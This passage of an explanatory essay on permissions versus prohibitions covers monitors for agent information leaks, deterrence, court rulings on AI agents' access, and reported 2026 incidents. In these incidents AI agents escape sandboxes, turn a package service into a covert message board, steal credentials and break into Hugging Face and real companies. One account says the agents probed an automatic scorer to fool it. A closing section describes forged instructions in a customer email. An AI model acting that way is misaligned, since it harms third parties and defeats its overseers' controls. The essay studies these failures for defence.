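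Harrison and colleagues did find one class of systems, called "mono-operational", for which an algorithm always works. Each command in these systems performs a single operation. They admit that such systems aren't very realistic. A command can't even create a file and record who owns it, because that takes two operations.

The take-grant model is more useful. According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in 1976 whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size. The model represents parties and resources as points in a graph and rights as labelled arrows between them. If X has the "take" right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y holds. If X has the "grant" right over Y, X can give Y any right that X holds. The only other ways to change the graph are for parties to create new points or give up rights.

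The two results give designers a reason to keep the rules for passing on permissions few and fixed. A shop whose rules fit the take-grant model could run the check after every change to its permission table. If it lets each department set its own conditions for sharing access, it may end up with a system that nobody can analyse.

Neither result covers the payout file, because both are about who can acquire a right. The agent never acquires the right to make large payments, so a correct checker would report no leak, and the customer would still get 350 euros. A designer can add such a route to the model, but only after someone has noticed it. Harrison and colleagues do this for indirect reading, in which one party reads a file through another. They write a command that enters the right "read" for the first party and immediately deletes it. This leaves the matrix unchanged, but the analysis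 now shows that this party could briefly read the file.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An agent may also reach a forbidden result on its own by taking several steps that are each permitted, such as two refunds of 175 euros. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this with a calendar task in which each disclosure was permissible but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to share. Without a guard, an agent built on the language model Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose, it still did so in 20. A guard that tracked the total reduced this to zero and blocked none of the 60 harmless control runs. A second agent, built on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

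Keeping a total works because all the evidence is in one run. Pandey and colleagues are more concerned with violations that show up only when somebody compares two runs. They imagine an assistant that schedules a team meeting and may share when its user is free or busy, but not why. In one run, the user is busy because of an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the user has a confidential job interview at the same hour, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so each message is acceptable by itself. But a colleague who knew the pattern could work out from "slot 11" that the user had an interview.

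The rule that the assistant has broken is a relaxed form of noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs must not affect public outputs. For any two runs *t* and *t*′, it states:

if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′)).

Here low(*t*) stands for the ordinary inputs, including the task, and hi(*t*) for the sensitive information that the agent may read. *D* picks out the part of that information that the task allows the agent to use, here whether each slot is free. The agent's output is obs(*t*), and α picks out its relevant features, such as which slots the agent offers. So if everything the agent may use is the same in two runs, what it discloses must also be the same.

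Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect a violation of this rule if it watches one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. A single run can be compared only with itself, and its output always equals its own output, so every run complies when taken alone. Flagging any run would therefore be a false alarm, so the monitor must let every run through.

Much of this follows from the definition of a false alarm, and Pandey and colleagues say that the ingredients are classical. A shop might be willing to accept some false alarms. For example, a monitor could block every message the assistant sends after reading why its user is busy, which would stop the leak but also block many harmless messages. The theorem also assumes that the agent has some freedom in what it discloses. If the task dictated exactly which slot to offer, the reasons could not affect what the agent offered.

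Comparing runs doesn't give certainty either, because language models choose partly at random. An assistant might offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the next by chance rather than because of the interview. A monitor has to collect many runs and test whether the choice varies with the secret, which gives only a statistical estimate.

To illustrate the theorem, Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the scheduling runs one action at a time. Eight of them never blocked anything in 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, but it also blocked a harmless run in one. All nine reliably blocked an obvious breach, in which the agent forwarded information to an outsider. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. The single-action judges had no way of knowing about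 the other run, so their failure doesn't show a lack of skill. The results also don't show how often the models flagged two harmless runs shown side by side, which an operator would need to know before relying on such comparisons.

The researchers had constructed the violation in this test. To see whether a real agent would commit it, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 through 80 scheduling episodes in which only the hidden reason varied, and found no leak. With that many episodes, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent. An early analysis had seemed to show a leak, but when the researchers read the raw outputs, they found that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to appear in different phrasings, so they had chosen the wrong α for the formula.

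Pandey and colleagues also looked at six existing kinds of safeguard for agents, from asking a human to approve each tool call to tracking where every piece of data came from, and found that none of them compares runs. They judged each kind by its published design and didn't run the software, so they could establish that the comparison is missing but not how well the other checks work.

A system can also prevent the leak without a monitor, by producing each message only from information the task allows the agent to use. If the scheduling assistant receives a calendar that marks each hour "free" or "busy" and has no permission to read the entries, it can't tell an interview from an ordinary meeting. It will also be less useful, since it can't offer an hour that its user has blocked out for a haircut but would happily move.

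## What holds a party that is able to break the rule?

A prohibition works only if the party it binds knows the rule, understands it as its author meant it, and has a reason to keep it. For example, a scheduling assistant that can read its user's calendar can tell that a haircut may be moved, but it can also see a job interview, and only a rule keeps it from telling others about the interview.

The clerk in the earlier example can refund any amount, though the staff handbook forbids refunds of more than 200 euros. If nobody has shown her the handbook, she may refund 350 euros for an espresso machine and think she has done well. If she has read it, she may think the limit applies to each payment and send two of 175 euros. If she understands the limit, she may still refund the 350 euros because the customer is her cousin. Dismissing her would be a poor response to the first two cases, since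 the first calls for better training and the second for clearer wording in the handbook.

### When a penalty is large enough

The economist Gary Becker analysed the clerk's reasons in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), an essay that treats offenders as people who compare what they might gain with what they might lose. In its simplest form, the condition for deterrence is

*p* × *f* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *f* the penalty and *g* the gain. Someone who breaks the rule gets *g* for certain and loses *f* with probability *p*, so the expected result is *g* − *pf*. Keeping the rule yields nothing, so breaking it pays whenever that figure is above zero.

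Suppose the cousin's espresso machine works perfectly, and he offers the clerk half of the 350-euro refund, or 175 euros. The shop reviews one refund in twenty. If it reviewed this one, it would dismiss her, which would cost her 3,000 euros in lost wages. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 3,000 = 150 euros, less than her gain, so the rule doesn't deter her. The shop could review one refund in ten, which raises the expected penalty to 300 euros, or keep reviewing one in twenty and add a 1,000-euro fine, which raises it to 200. Either change would be enough to deter her, and the fine looks cheaper for the shop.

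The fine may no longer deter her if she makes such refunds often. Suppose she gains 1,750 euros from ten of them in a month, and the shop reviews its sample at the end of the month. It can dismiss and fine her only once. If it reviews one refund in twenty, the chance that it reviews at least one of hers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, so even the 4,000-euro penalty costs her only about 1,600 euros on average, less than she gained. If it reviews one in ten, the chance is about 65 per cent, and the original 3,000-euro penalty costs her about 1,950 euros on average, more than she gained.

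The formula also treats a 5 per cent risk of losing 3,000 euros as equal to a certain loss of 150 euros, though a cautious clerk would fear the risk more. And *p* has to be the chance as the clerk sees it. If the shop reviews every refund but never tells her, she may think nobody checks.

Many clerks would refuse the cousin even if nobody checked, because they would be ashamed to accept. If *c* is the amount of money that would just offset the shame, the condition becomes *pf* + *c* > *g*. The clerk facing an expected penalty of 150 euros would turn down 175 if *c* were more than 25 euros. Unlike the penalty, *c* isn't multiplied by *p*, so it is the only part that still deters the clerk when nobody checks.

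### Email warnings at a hospital

Hospitals rely heavily on prohibitions, because a doctor may urgently need the record of a patient she has never met. *Continuance compliance of privacy policy of electronic medical records* reports a survey about motivation and habit at a hospital where about 2,900 of 3,511 employees could open electronic patient records.

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, tested a mild response to staff who misuse such access. From January to July 2018, the monitoring system of a large academic medical centre flagged 444 medical staff who had opened the record of a patient they weren't treating. The paper describes them as lacking "access permission", but they could open the records, so in the terms used here they were able and forbidden. On the night they were flagged, 219 of them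 received an email stating that the hospital had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violated privacy. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
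| Repeats involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |

The email imposed no penalty, and the hospital later disciplined offenders in both groups. The email most likely worked by changing what employees believed about *p*. An unwarned employee had opened a record, seen nothing happen, and could reasonably conclude that nobody was watching. But the email also restated the rule, which some employees may not have known or understood before. The trial can't separate the two effects. Nearly all the repeats involved the same patient as before, which suggests that these employees were following a particular person rather than browsing.

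Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomized, but they also write that the warned employees were "randomly selected", without explaining how. If somebody at the hospital chose whom to warn, the two groups may have differed from the start, for example because the warned employees had committed less serious violations. That difference would have to be extreme to explain a gap between 2 and 40 per cent. The paper's description of its statistics also mentions a test comparing hospitals' Medicaid costs, which seems to belong to a different study, but the counts in the table don't depend on that test. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for detecting improper access to patient records, so he had a commercial interest in the result.

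Even if the effect is as large as it looks, it comes from one hospital and from people who had already broken the rule once. The trial didn't measure how many employees the rule had stopped from opening a record in the first place.

### A policeman with a valid password

An employer can do little more than dismiss an employee who breaks a rule, but the state can raise *f* much further by making the violation a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) provides up to ten years in prison for anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Courts disagreed for years about whether breaking an employer's rules counted as exceeding authorized access, until the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

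Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo complained to the sheriff's office, and the FBI set up a sting in which Albo offered Van Buren about 5,000 dollars to look up a licence plate in the police database. Albo said the plate belonged to a woman he had met at a strip club and that he wanted to be sure she wasn't an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid credentials. His training had covered the rule against using the database for personal purposes, so he understood the rule but lacked a sufficient reason to keep it.

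A technical restriction would have been hard to design, because an officer can enter the same licence plate number for a bribe as for an investigation. The database would have needed some evidence of the officer's purpose.

A jury convicted Van Buren under the CFAA, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. The Act's definition covers a person who has authorised access to a computer and uses it to obtain information that he is "not entitled so to obtain". The majority took "so" to mean "by using a computer that he is authorised to access". An employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X therefore breaks the law by opening Folder X, but not by opening Folder Y for a bad reason. Under the government's reading, the same employee could lawfully open Folder Y to prepare for a meeting, then commit a crime by opening it to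 help write a job application to a competitor.

The majority called its test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or can't access an area of the system. It found support in the Act's history, since Congress had removed the 1984 version's reference to the purposes for which people used their access. The Act's definitions of damage and loss also concern technological harm, such as corrupted files, and Van Buren's search hadn't corrupted anything. The majority also pointed out that many employers allow only business use of their computers. If breaking such a rule were a crime, employees who read the news on those computers would be criminals. In dissent, Justice Thomas argued from property law, where a person's right to use somebody else's property depends on the circumstances.

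The Act therefore penalizes getting past a missing permission. Breaking a prohibition while using access one has isn't this offence, though it may be another. Schneier (2021) explained in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA* that prosecutors need different charges for rogue employees with legitimate access, but that former employees whose access has been revoked can still violate the Act. The Cato Institute noted that accepting a bribe is illegal in any case. For a police department, the ruling removes one possible penalty from *f*, which makes it more important to audit searches and to tell officers about the audits.

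### Can words close a gate?

Orin Kerr, a law professor, had argued since 2003 that computer-crime law should distinguish restrictions made by code, such as a password prompt, from restrictions made by contract, such as a line in a website's terms of service. On his view, only someone who gets around a restriction made by code should be guilty of unauthorised access. This is close to the distinction between missing permissions and prohibitions, but Kerr was asking which restrictions the criminal law should back, rather than which ones stop people.

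Justice Barrett cited Kerr's work five times in the majority opinion, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, but she didn't adopt his answer. Footnote 8 leaves open whether only technology can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too. Schneier found the footnote confusing because he thought the ruling had decided exactly that. Kerr wrote in Lawfare that the Act doesn't make it a crime to violate terms of service, but he was disappointed that the Court hadn't said more clearly what counts as a closed gate. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* predicted that lower courts would read the gate metaphor narrowly, but acknowledged that a cease-and-desist letter might still close a gate.

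One appeals court had already given such a letter that effect. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that reached Facebook accounts with passwords their owners had shared. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could revoke the company's access and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised under the CFAA, even though the letter had not disabled the passwords.

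### Amazon v. Perplexity

The question came up again with AI agents such as the assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, which can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and buy them. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Comet broke both rules and that Amazon couldn't tell Comet's activity from a human customer's. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against Perplexity while the case continued.

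Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit. At the June hearing, Stockopedia reported, one judge suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) proposes settling such cases by asking on whose behalf someone uses a shared password. Under his test, a person given someone else's credentials is authorised only while acting as that person's agent, in the legal sense of a representative. Kerr compares this to an employee who has a key to his employer's house so that he can feed the pets.

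The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction in August. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges regarded the assistant as "a tool, not a person". They reasoned that the users had accessed Amazon through their own computers, so Perplexity hadn't accessed it at all. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

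Amazon then turned to contract law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. It filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse's users now saw a notice that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated Amazon's conditions. Amazon was using both a block and a rule, but it can block only visitors it recognises, and it complained that Muse didn't identify itself either. Amazon has only the rule in its terms to rely on when an agent passes for a customer.

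The case against Perplexity is still undecided. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The appeals court relied on users reaching Amazon through their own computers, so the outcome may depend partly on whose machine sends the request.

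### What carries over to software

If an agent is a tool, a court can't fine it, and it has no job to lose. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues more generally that the controls organisations use on employees don't transfer directly to software. Companies can trust employees with wide access because so much else constrains them, including professional judgement, supervision, and the prospect of losing money, a job or a reputation. An employee who is able and formally authorised to do something may still hold back because it would be wrong in the circumstances.

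Shajari accepts that some of these controls have software versions. Separation of duties can become independent approval, a written procedure can become a machine-readable policy, and a supervisor's intervention can become a step where a human must authorise the action. Other controls have no straightforward equivalent, because agents don't inherently feel professional responsibility, adopt an organisation's norms, care about a career or face penalties as people do.

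The controls that translate well are mostly those that no longer need the agent's cooperation, such as the supervisor's credential that the payment service can require for a large refund. If the argument is right, it is a reason to replace prohibitions with missing permissions wherever software can check the condition.

Shajari argues for this difference between people and agents without testing it, and may be too generous to employees. The 444 people in the hospital trial were all professional medical staff, yet 40 per cent of those who heard nothing broke the rule again, so professional duty alone hadn't stopped them.

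The word "inherently" also matters, because a language model can acquire dispositions through training, much as a new clerk learns the shop's norms. In training, the developer adjusts the model's learned numbers to make some responses more likely. Developers train models to follow an operator's instructions, including limits such as the one on refunds. This disposition corresponds to *c* in the clerk's calculation, because it can restrain the agent even in conversations that nobody will ever read.

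Becker's condition applies literally to one common kind of training, in which the developer scores a model's attempts and reinforces those that score well. Suppose the developer simulates a refund desk and awards one point for each satisfied customer. A grader deducts five points when it detects a refund above the limit, and refusing the customer scores zero. If the grader detects one such refund in ten, the model averages 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points by breaking the rule, and training makes violations more likely. If it detects one in four, the average is −0.25, and training makes them rarer. A developer whose grader misses too many violations can therefore teach a model to ignore the rule, even while penalising every violation the grader detects.

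The shop usually can't retrain the model, so it has to rely on instructions and monitoring. Instructions make the rule known more reliably than a handbook does, because the software can include the system prompt in every conversation. They can still be ambiguous, since the model has to decide whether "no refund above 200 euros" covers a 300-euro gift voucher, and they remain vulnerable to prompt injection. The shop can add a threat, such as "you will be shut down if you exceed the limit". This may change what the model does, but it works as another instruction, because the shop has no wages to withhold if the model breaks the rule.

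Monitoring changes more in the move from people to software. An employee remembers a warning, but an agent without a memory of earlier conversations can't, so whoever reads the logs has to make the correction by rewriting the prompt, telling the developer, or withdrawing the credential. Rewriting the prompt has one advantage over the hospital's emails because a single new line reaches every later conversation, though a badly worded line does too.

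Penalties can still influence the people around the agent. The shop pays for every wrong refund, so it has a reason to write good instructions and check the logs. That reason is weaker when someone else bears the loss, as may happen when a shopping assistant breaks a retailer's terms. Amazon and Perplexity are disputing, in part, who should bear that loss.

The shop also needs to know how strong the trained disposition is. It could send the agent 1,000 test requests for refunds above the limit. Even if the agent refused them all, the true failure rate for requests of that kind could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 such requests in a year would lead to 30 forbidden refunds. The result also holds only for the agent that was tested. Shajari points out that an agent can change through a new model, prompt, tool or memory while its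 identity and credentials stay the same. A shop that switches models therefore gives the old model's access to one that the test did not cover.

Shajari's remedy is to let an agent's permitted range shrink and grow with the evidence for trusting it. The party that the agent works for sets a ceiling, *A*. At any time *t*, the agent's current range, *A*ₑ(*t*), must satisfy

{*q* : *q* satisfies *A*ₑ(*t*)} ⊆ {*q* : *q* satisfies *A*},

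where *q* is any request with real consequences. In words, the agent may never do anything that the ceiling rules out, but it may temporarily be allowed less. (Shajari calls this range "authority", a different use of the word from Miller's.) The shop could set the ceiling at 200 euros and have the payment service drop the limit to 50 whenever the model changes, until the new one has passed the tests.

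The scheme also handles outdated approvals, like the ticket that outlasted the agent's entry on the access list. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41 of the agent's limits and waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, the trading limit is lowered because of new evidence, and the version number rises to 42. An enforcement point that compares the two version numbers rejects the order.

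Shajari tested this mechanism only in trading, with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. The tests support the claim that the software rejects stale orders, but they don't compare agents with employees. Shajari concedes that writing a requirement into the system guarantees nothing if the system can't reliably observe or enforce it. The shop can encode "no more than 50 euros this week" because the request includes the amount. "Refund only customers who are telling the truth" remains a prohibition because the payment service receives only an order number and an amount.

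## How do missing permissions fail under attack?

When the payment service enforces the 200-euro limit, persuading the agent to exceed it doesn't help an attacker, because the service will reject the request. The attacker has to find a fault in how the service enforces the limit. Even with no attacker involved, an agent that keeps trying to finish a task the limit prevents also has to find such a fault.

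### Five kinds of failure

| What has gone wrong | In the shop | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The barrier isn't where its owner believes it is. | A technician switched on the refund limit in the test copy of the payment service but not in the live one. | Switch it on, then send a forbidden request to make sure. |
| The enforcement point has a flaw. | The service compares numbers but ignores currencies, so it accepts a refund of 200 Kuwaiti dinars, which is worth far more than 200 euros. | Correct the program. |
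| The attacker has a valid credential. | A supervisor's key is in a log file that the agent can read. | Cancel the key and issue a new one. |
| A permitted path leads further than intended. | The agent writes a large payment into the payout file, and the finance program makes it. | Limit what the finance program will pay for the agent. |
| Permissions have accumulated. | The agent got access to the office mailbox in March and the right to request password resets in June. Supervisors' reset links arrive in that mailbox. | Remove permissions that no current task needs. |

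The shop can find a missing or flawed check by sending test requests and seeing which ones succeed. These tests don't detect the problems with the leaked key or the payout file, because the payment service handles both correctly. As with the confused deputy at Tymshare, every check works as designed but the result is still wrong. To find these faults, the shop has to search for copies of its keys and trace the effects of each permitted action. Accumulated permissions are easy to overlook because each one was reasonable when somebody granted it.

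### What the failures have in common

None of these failures depends on how the attacker words the request. The flawed service pays the 200 dinars whether the agent pleads, lies or gives no reason, and a sterner sentence in the system prompt doesn't mend the check. (A language model acting as judge is the exception, since it can be persuaded.)

Once somebody has found the currency flaw, the same request works every time. Finding the flaw may take great skill, but repeating the request takes very little, so many weaker agents can use what one capable agent found. A prohibition, by contrast, may hold in one conversation and fail in the next.

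Attackers usually have to try several requests before one works, and the service logs each refusal, which warns the shop. The shop gets no warning if the barrier is absent or the attacker has a valid key, because the service then doesn't refuse the requests.

A repair protects every conversation at once. After the shop corrects the currency check, no agent can use that flaw again, however it phrases the request. But the repair doesn't recover anything the attacker already took, such as copies of other keys, and there may be another flaw nearby.

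### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

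Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. Because the agents needed software packages, OpenAI let the sandboxes reach Artifactory, an internal package service that could fetch packages from outside. This created a path from each agent through Artifactory to the internet. In Miller's terms, reaching the internet was therefore in TA, the set of effects for which a path exists, before anyone had found a flaw.

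Many tasks used the same Artifactory credential, which let agents write files as well as fetch packages. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Agents that found such notes began to leave their own, and the service became a message board. The agents' permitted access was enough for this, although it allowed more than OpenAI had intended. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw to make Artifactory contact outside addresses for them. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.

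On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym found a flaw that let them exchange the shared credential for an administrator's. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The barrier had left a record, and people had read it but misjudged how serious the problem was.

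The agents overloaded Artifactory, and it became unavailable on 4 July. Responders investigated, found that agents had taken it over, and shut it down. They revoked the agents' credentials, stopped giving new tasks the shared credential, closed the vulnerable routes and brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new version failed. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July an agent reached the public internet again. The repair had fixed the known flaws but left the path through Artifactory in place, and the agents found another flaw along it in less than two days.

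On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through Artifactory.

The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Agents used these, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets. They found more credentials there, which gave them access to other systems, and they downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one worker to having administrative access in several clusters of machines. Agents in separate test runs reused the techniques and keys that others had posted, so a single discovery helped many of them.

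Some missing permissions still restricted access even then. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a temporary credential belonging to a production machine. The agent could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems rejected its attempts to list other resources or read their secrets. The credential had been set up with least privilege, which limited what the agent could do after obtaining it.

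OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Although the same barriers failed in either case, the organisations disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the test, while METR and Redwood concluded that they could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

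### How the companies found out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Co-founder Thomas Wolf later recalled that Hugging Face's security team had first noticed many simultaneous attack attempts, according to ETN's Finnish news report *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI to investigate Artifactory again, and on 20 July the two companies found that they had been tracing the same stolen credentials.

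The 19 July activity included agents built on a different unreleased model. Agents in the earlier attack had left material for Artifactory's signing key, the secret it uses to certify credentials, in a part of its storage that anyone could read, and the new agents had found it. With the key, they could make themselves administrators without finding a new flaw, and cancelling one credential would not have stopped them from making another. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and later took Artifactory out of the environment.

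OpenAI had switched off several safeguards for these tests to measure everything the models could do. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products, the system prompts used in those products, or "auto-review", in which a second model examines risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the production system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than one per cent of its previous level. It also found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined.

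A company ran these tests on its own products, so independent replication would make the results more convincing. Forlini notes that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how clearly it forbade them to leave the sandbox. With the other safeguards off, containment depended heavily on the missing permissions.

### Anthropic's missing barrier

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests, and on 30 July it published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The tests came from an outside company, Irregular, and the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation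 without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet.

In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that company in four runs, and it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

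The models at OpenAI had to defeat a barrier, whereas these models used an open connection. The sentence about having no internet access described a restriction that didn't exist and didn't forbid anything, and none of the prompts said which systems were off limits. The false description may have done harm, since a model that believes it has no internet access has a reason to treat whatever it reaches as part of the exercise.

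Anthropic initially relied heavily on that explanation, but revised it in September after a closer study. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Both can be true, because the open connection made the attacks possible and the models' dispositions determined whether they used it.

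An absent barrier also gives no warning. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light only in August. At OpenAI, by contrast, the agents' attacks had set off alerts and crashed a service.

Other companies' tests had the same fault. OpenAI disclosed that a model in one of its Irregular tests had attacked a real website, and Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single issue in one test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured and that the company had corrected this the same day. One supplier's mistake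 had left several customers' tests without isolation controls, which supports the view in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* that the problem was in how the tests were supplied rather than in four separate model failures.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently. Its November report on Anthropic is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

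Anthropic later cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding less serious cases, which Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes. In one, a local government's online map sent every visitor's browser an access token that also worked for data the public normally has to pay for. Mythos 5 used such tokens to get that data directly from the map's server. Several models also used free link shorteners to get around a limit on the length of web addresses their tools would fetch. The limit applied to the address the model entered but not to the one it redirected to, much like a file check that doesn't follow symbolic links.

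### Can barriers hold capable agents?

These events could mean that barriers can't hold capable agents for long. The agents at OpenAI found several previously unknown flaws and got past a repair in less than two days. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that another agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. No court has tested these claims.

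The events could instead mean that the agents had permissions they should never have had. This explains Anthropic's incidents well, because there was no barrier to fail, and it also explains much of what happened at OpenAI. An agent that had already broken out of its sandbox still couldn't connect to the internet directly, and it escaped only through a service that OpenAI had left within its reach. The isolation had come to depend on Artifactory, a large general-purpose product that could hardly meet Anderson's condition that a checking mechanism be small enough to verify. For a test with a known list of packages, OpenAI could have copied the packages into the sandbox beforehand and provided no connection.

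But after any break-in, somebody can point to a permission that should have been missing. A company can make the second explanation testable only by listing, before the test begins, every service an agent can reach and every path onward from it. If the agent escapes along a listed path, the company had left that path open. If it escapes by an unlisted path, either the list was wrong or the barrier itself failed, and investigators can find out which. The company would also have to update the list after every change, since OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

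A laboratory could separate the two explanations more directly by giving the same model the same unsolvable tasks and the same amount of time in several environments, each with one fewer reachable service. If escapes stopped once no services were reachable, the open paths were the cause. If agents kept escaping by breaking the sandbox itself, that kind of barrier would be too weak for that model. Repeating the experiment with newer models in an unchanged environment would show how quickly a barrier becomes less effective as agents become more skilled.

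The laboratory would also have to publish the runs in which nothing escaped. News reports and lawsuits describe barriers that failed, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many held.

The published record shows that capable agents can break individual barriers, but not that they can break every one. Agents took control of the virtual machine around a sandbox on 9 July, and on 19 July they used a publicly known Linux flaw to break out of a container, another kind of isolated environment. However, OpenAI's network controls stopped the direct connection, and Hugging Face's limits on the machine credential also held. This favours placing several independent restrictions between an agent and anything valuable, and removing the services that lead around them. The 20 September episode could change that judgement. If the agent used a connection that OpenAI had deliberately left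 open, the case resembles Artifactory, but if it broke through a hardened barrier with no such connection, that would be much stronger evidence that barriers can't hold.

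## How do prohibitions fail under attack?

If the shop's only refund limit is a sentence in the system prompt, an attacker who wants 350 euros just has to get the model to request the refund.

### Five ways a rule gives way

An attacker can forge an instruction so that it seems to come from someone entitled to change the rule. A customer's email might contain a paragraph formatted like a notice from the shop's management, raising the refund limit to 500 euros. If the model mistakes the paragraph for the shop's own text, the 350-euro refund no longer looks forbidden.

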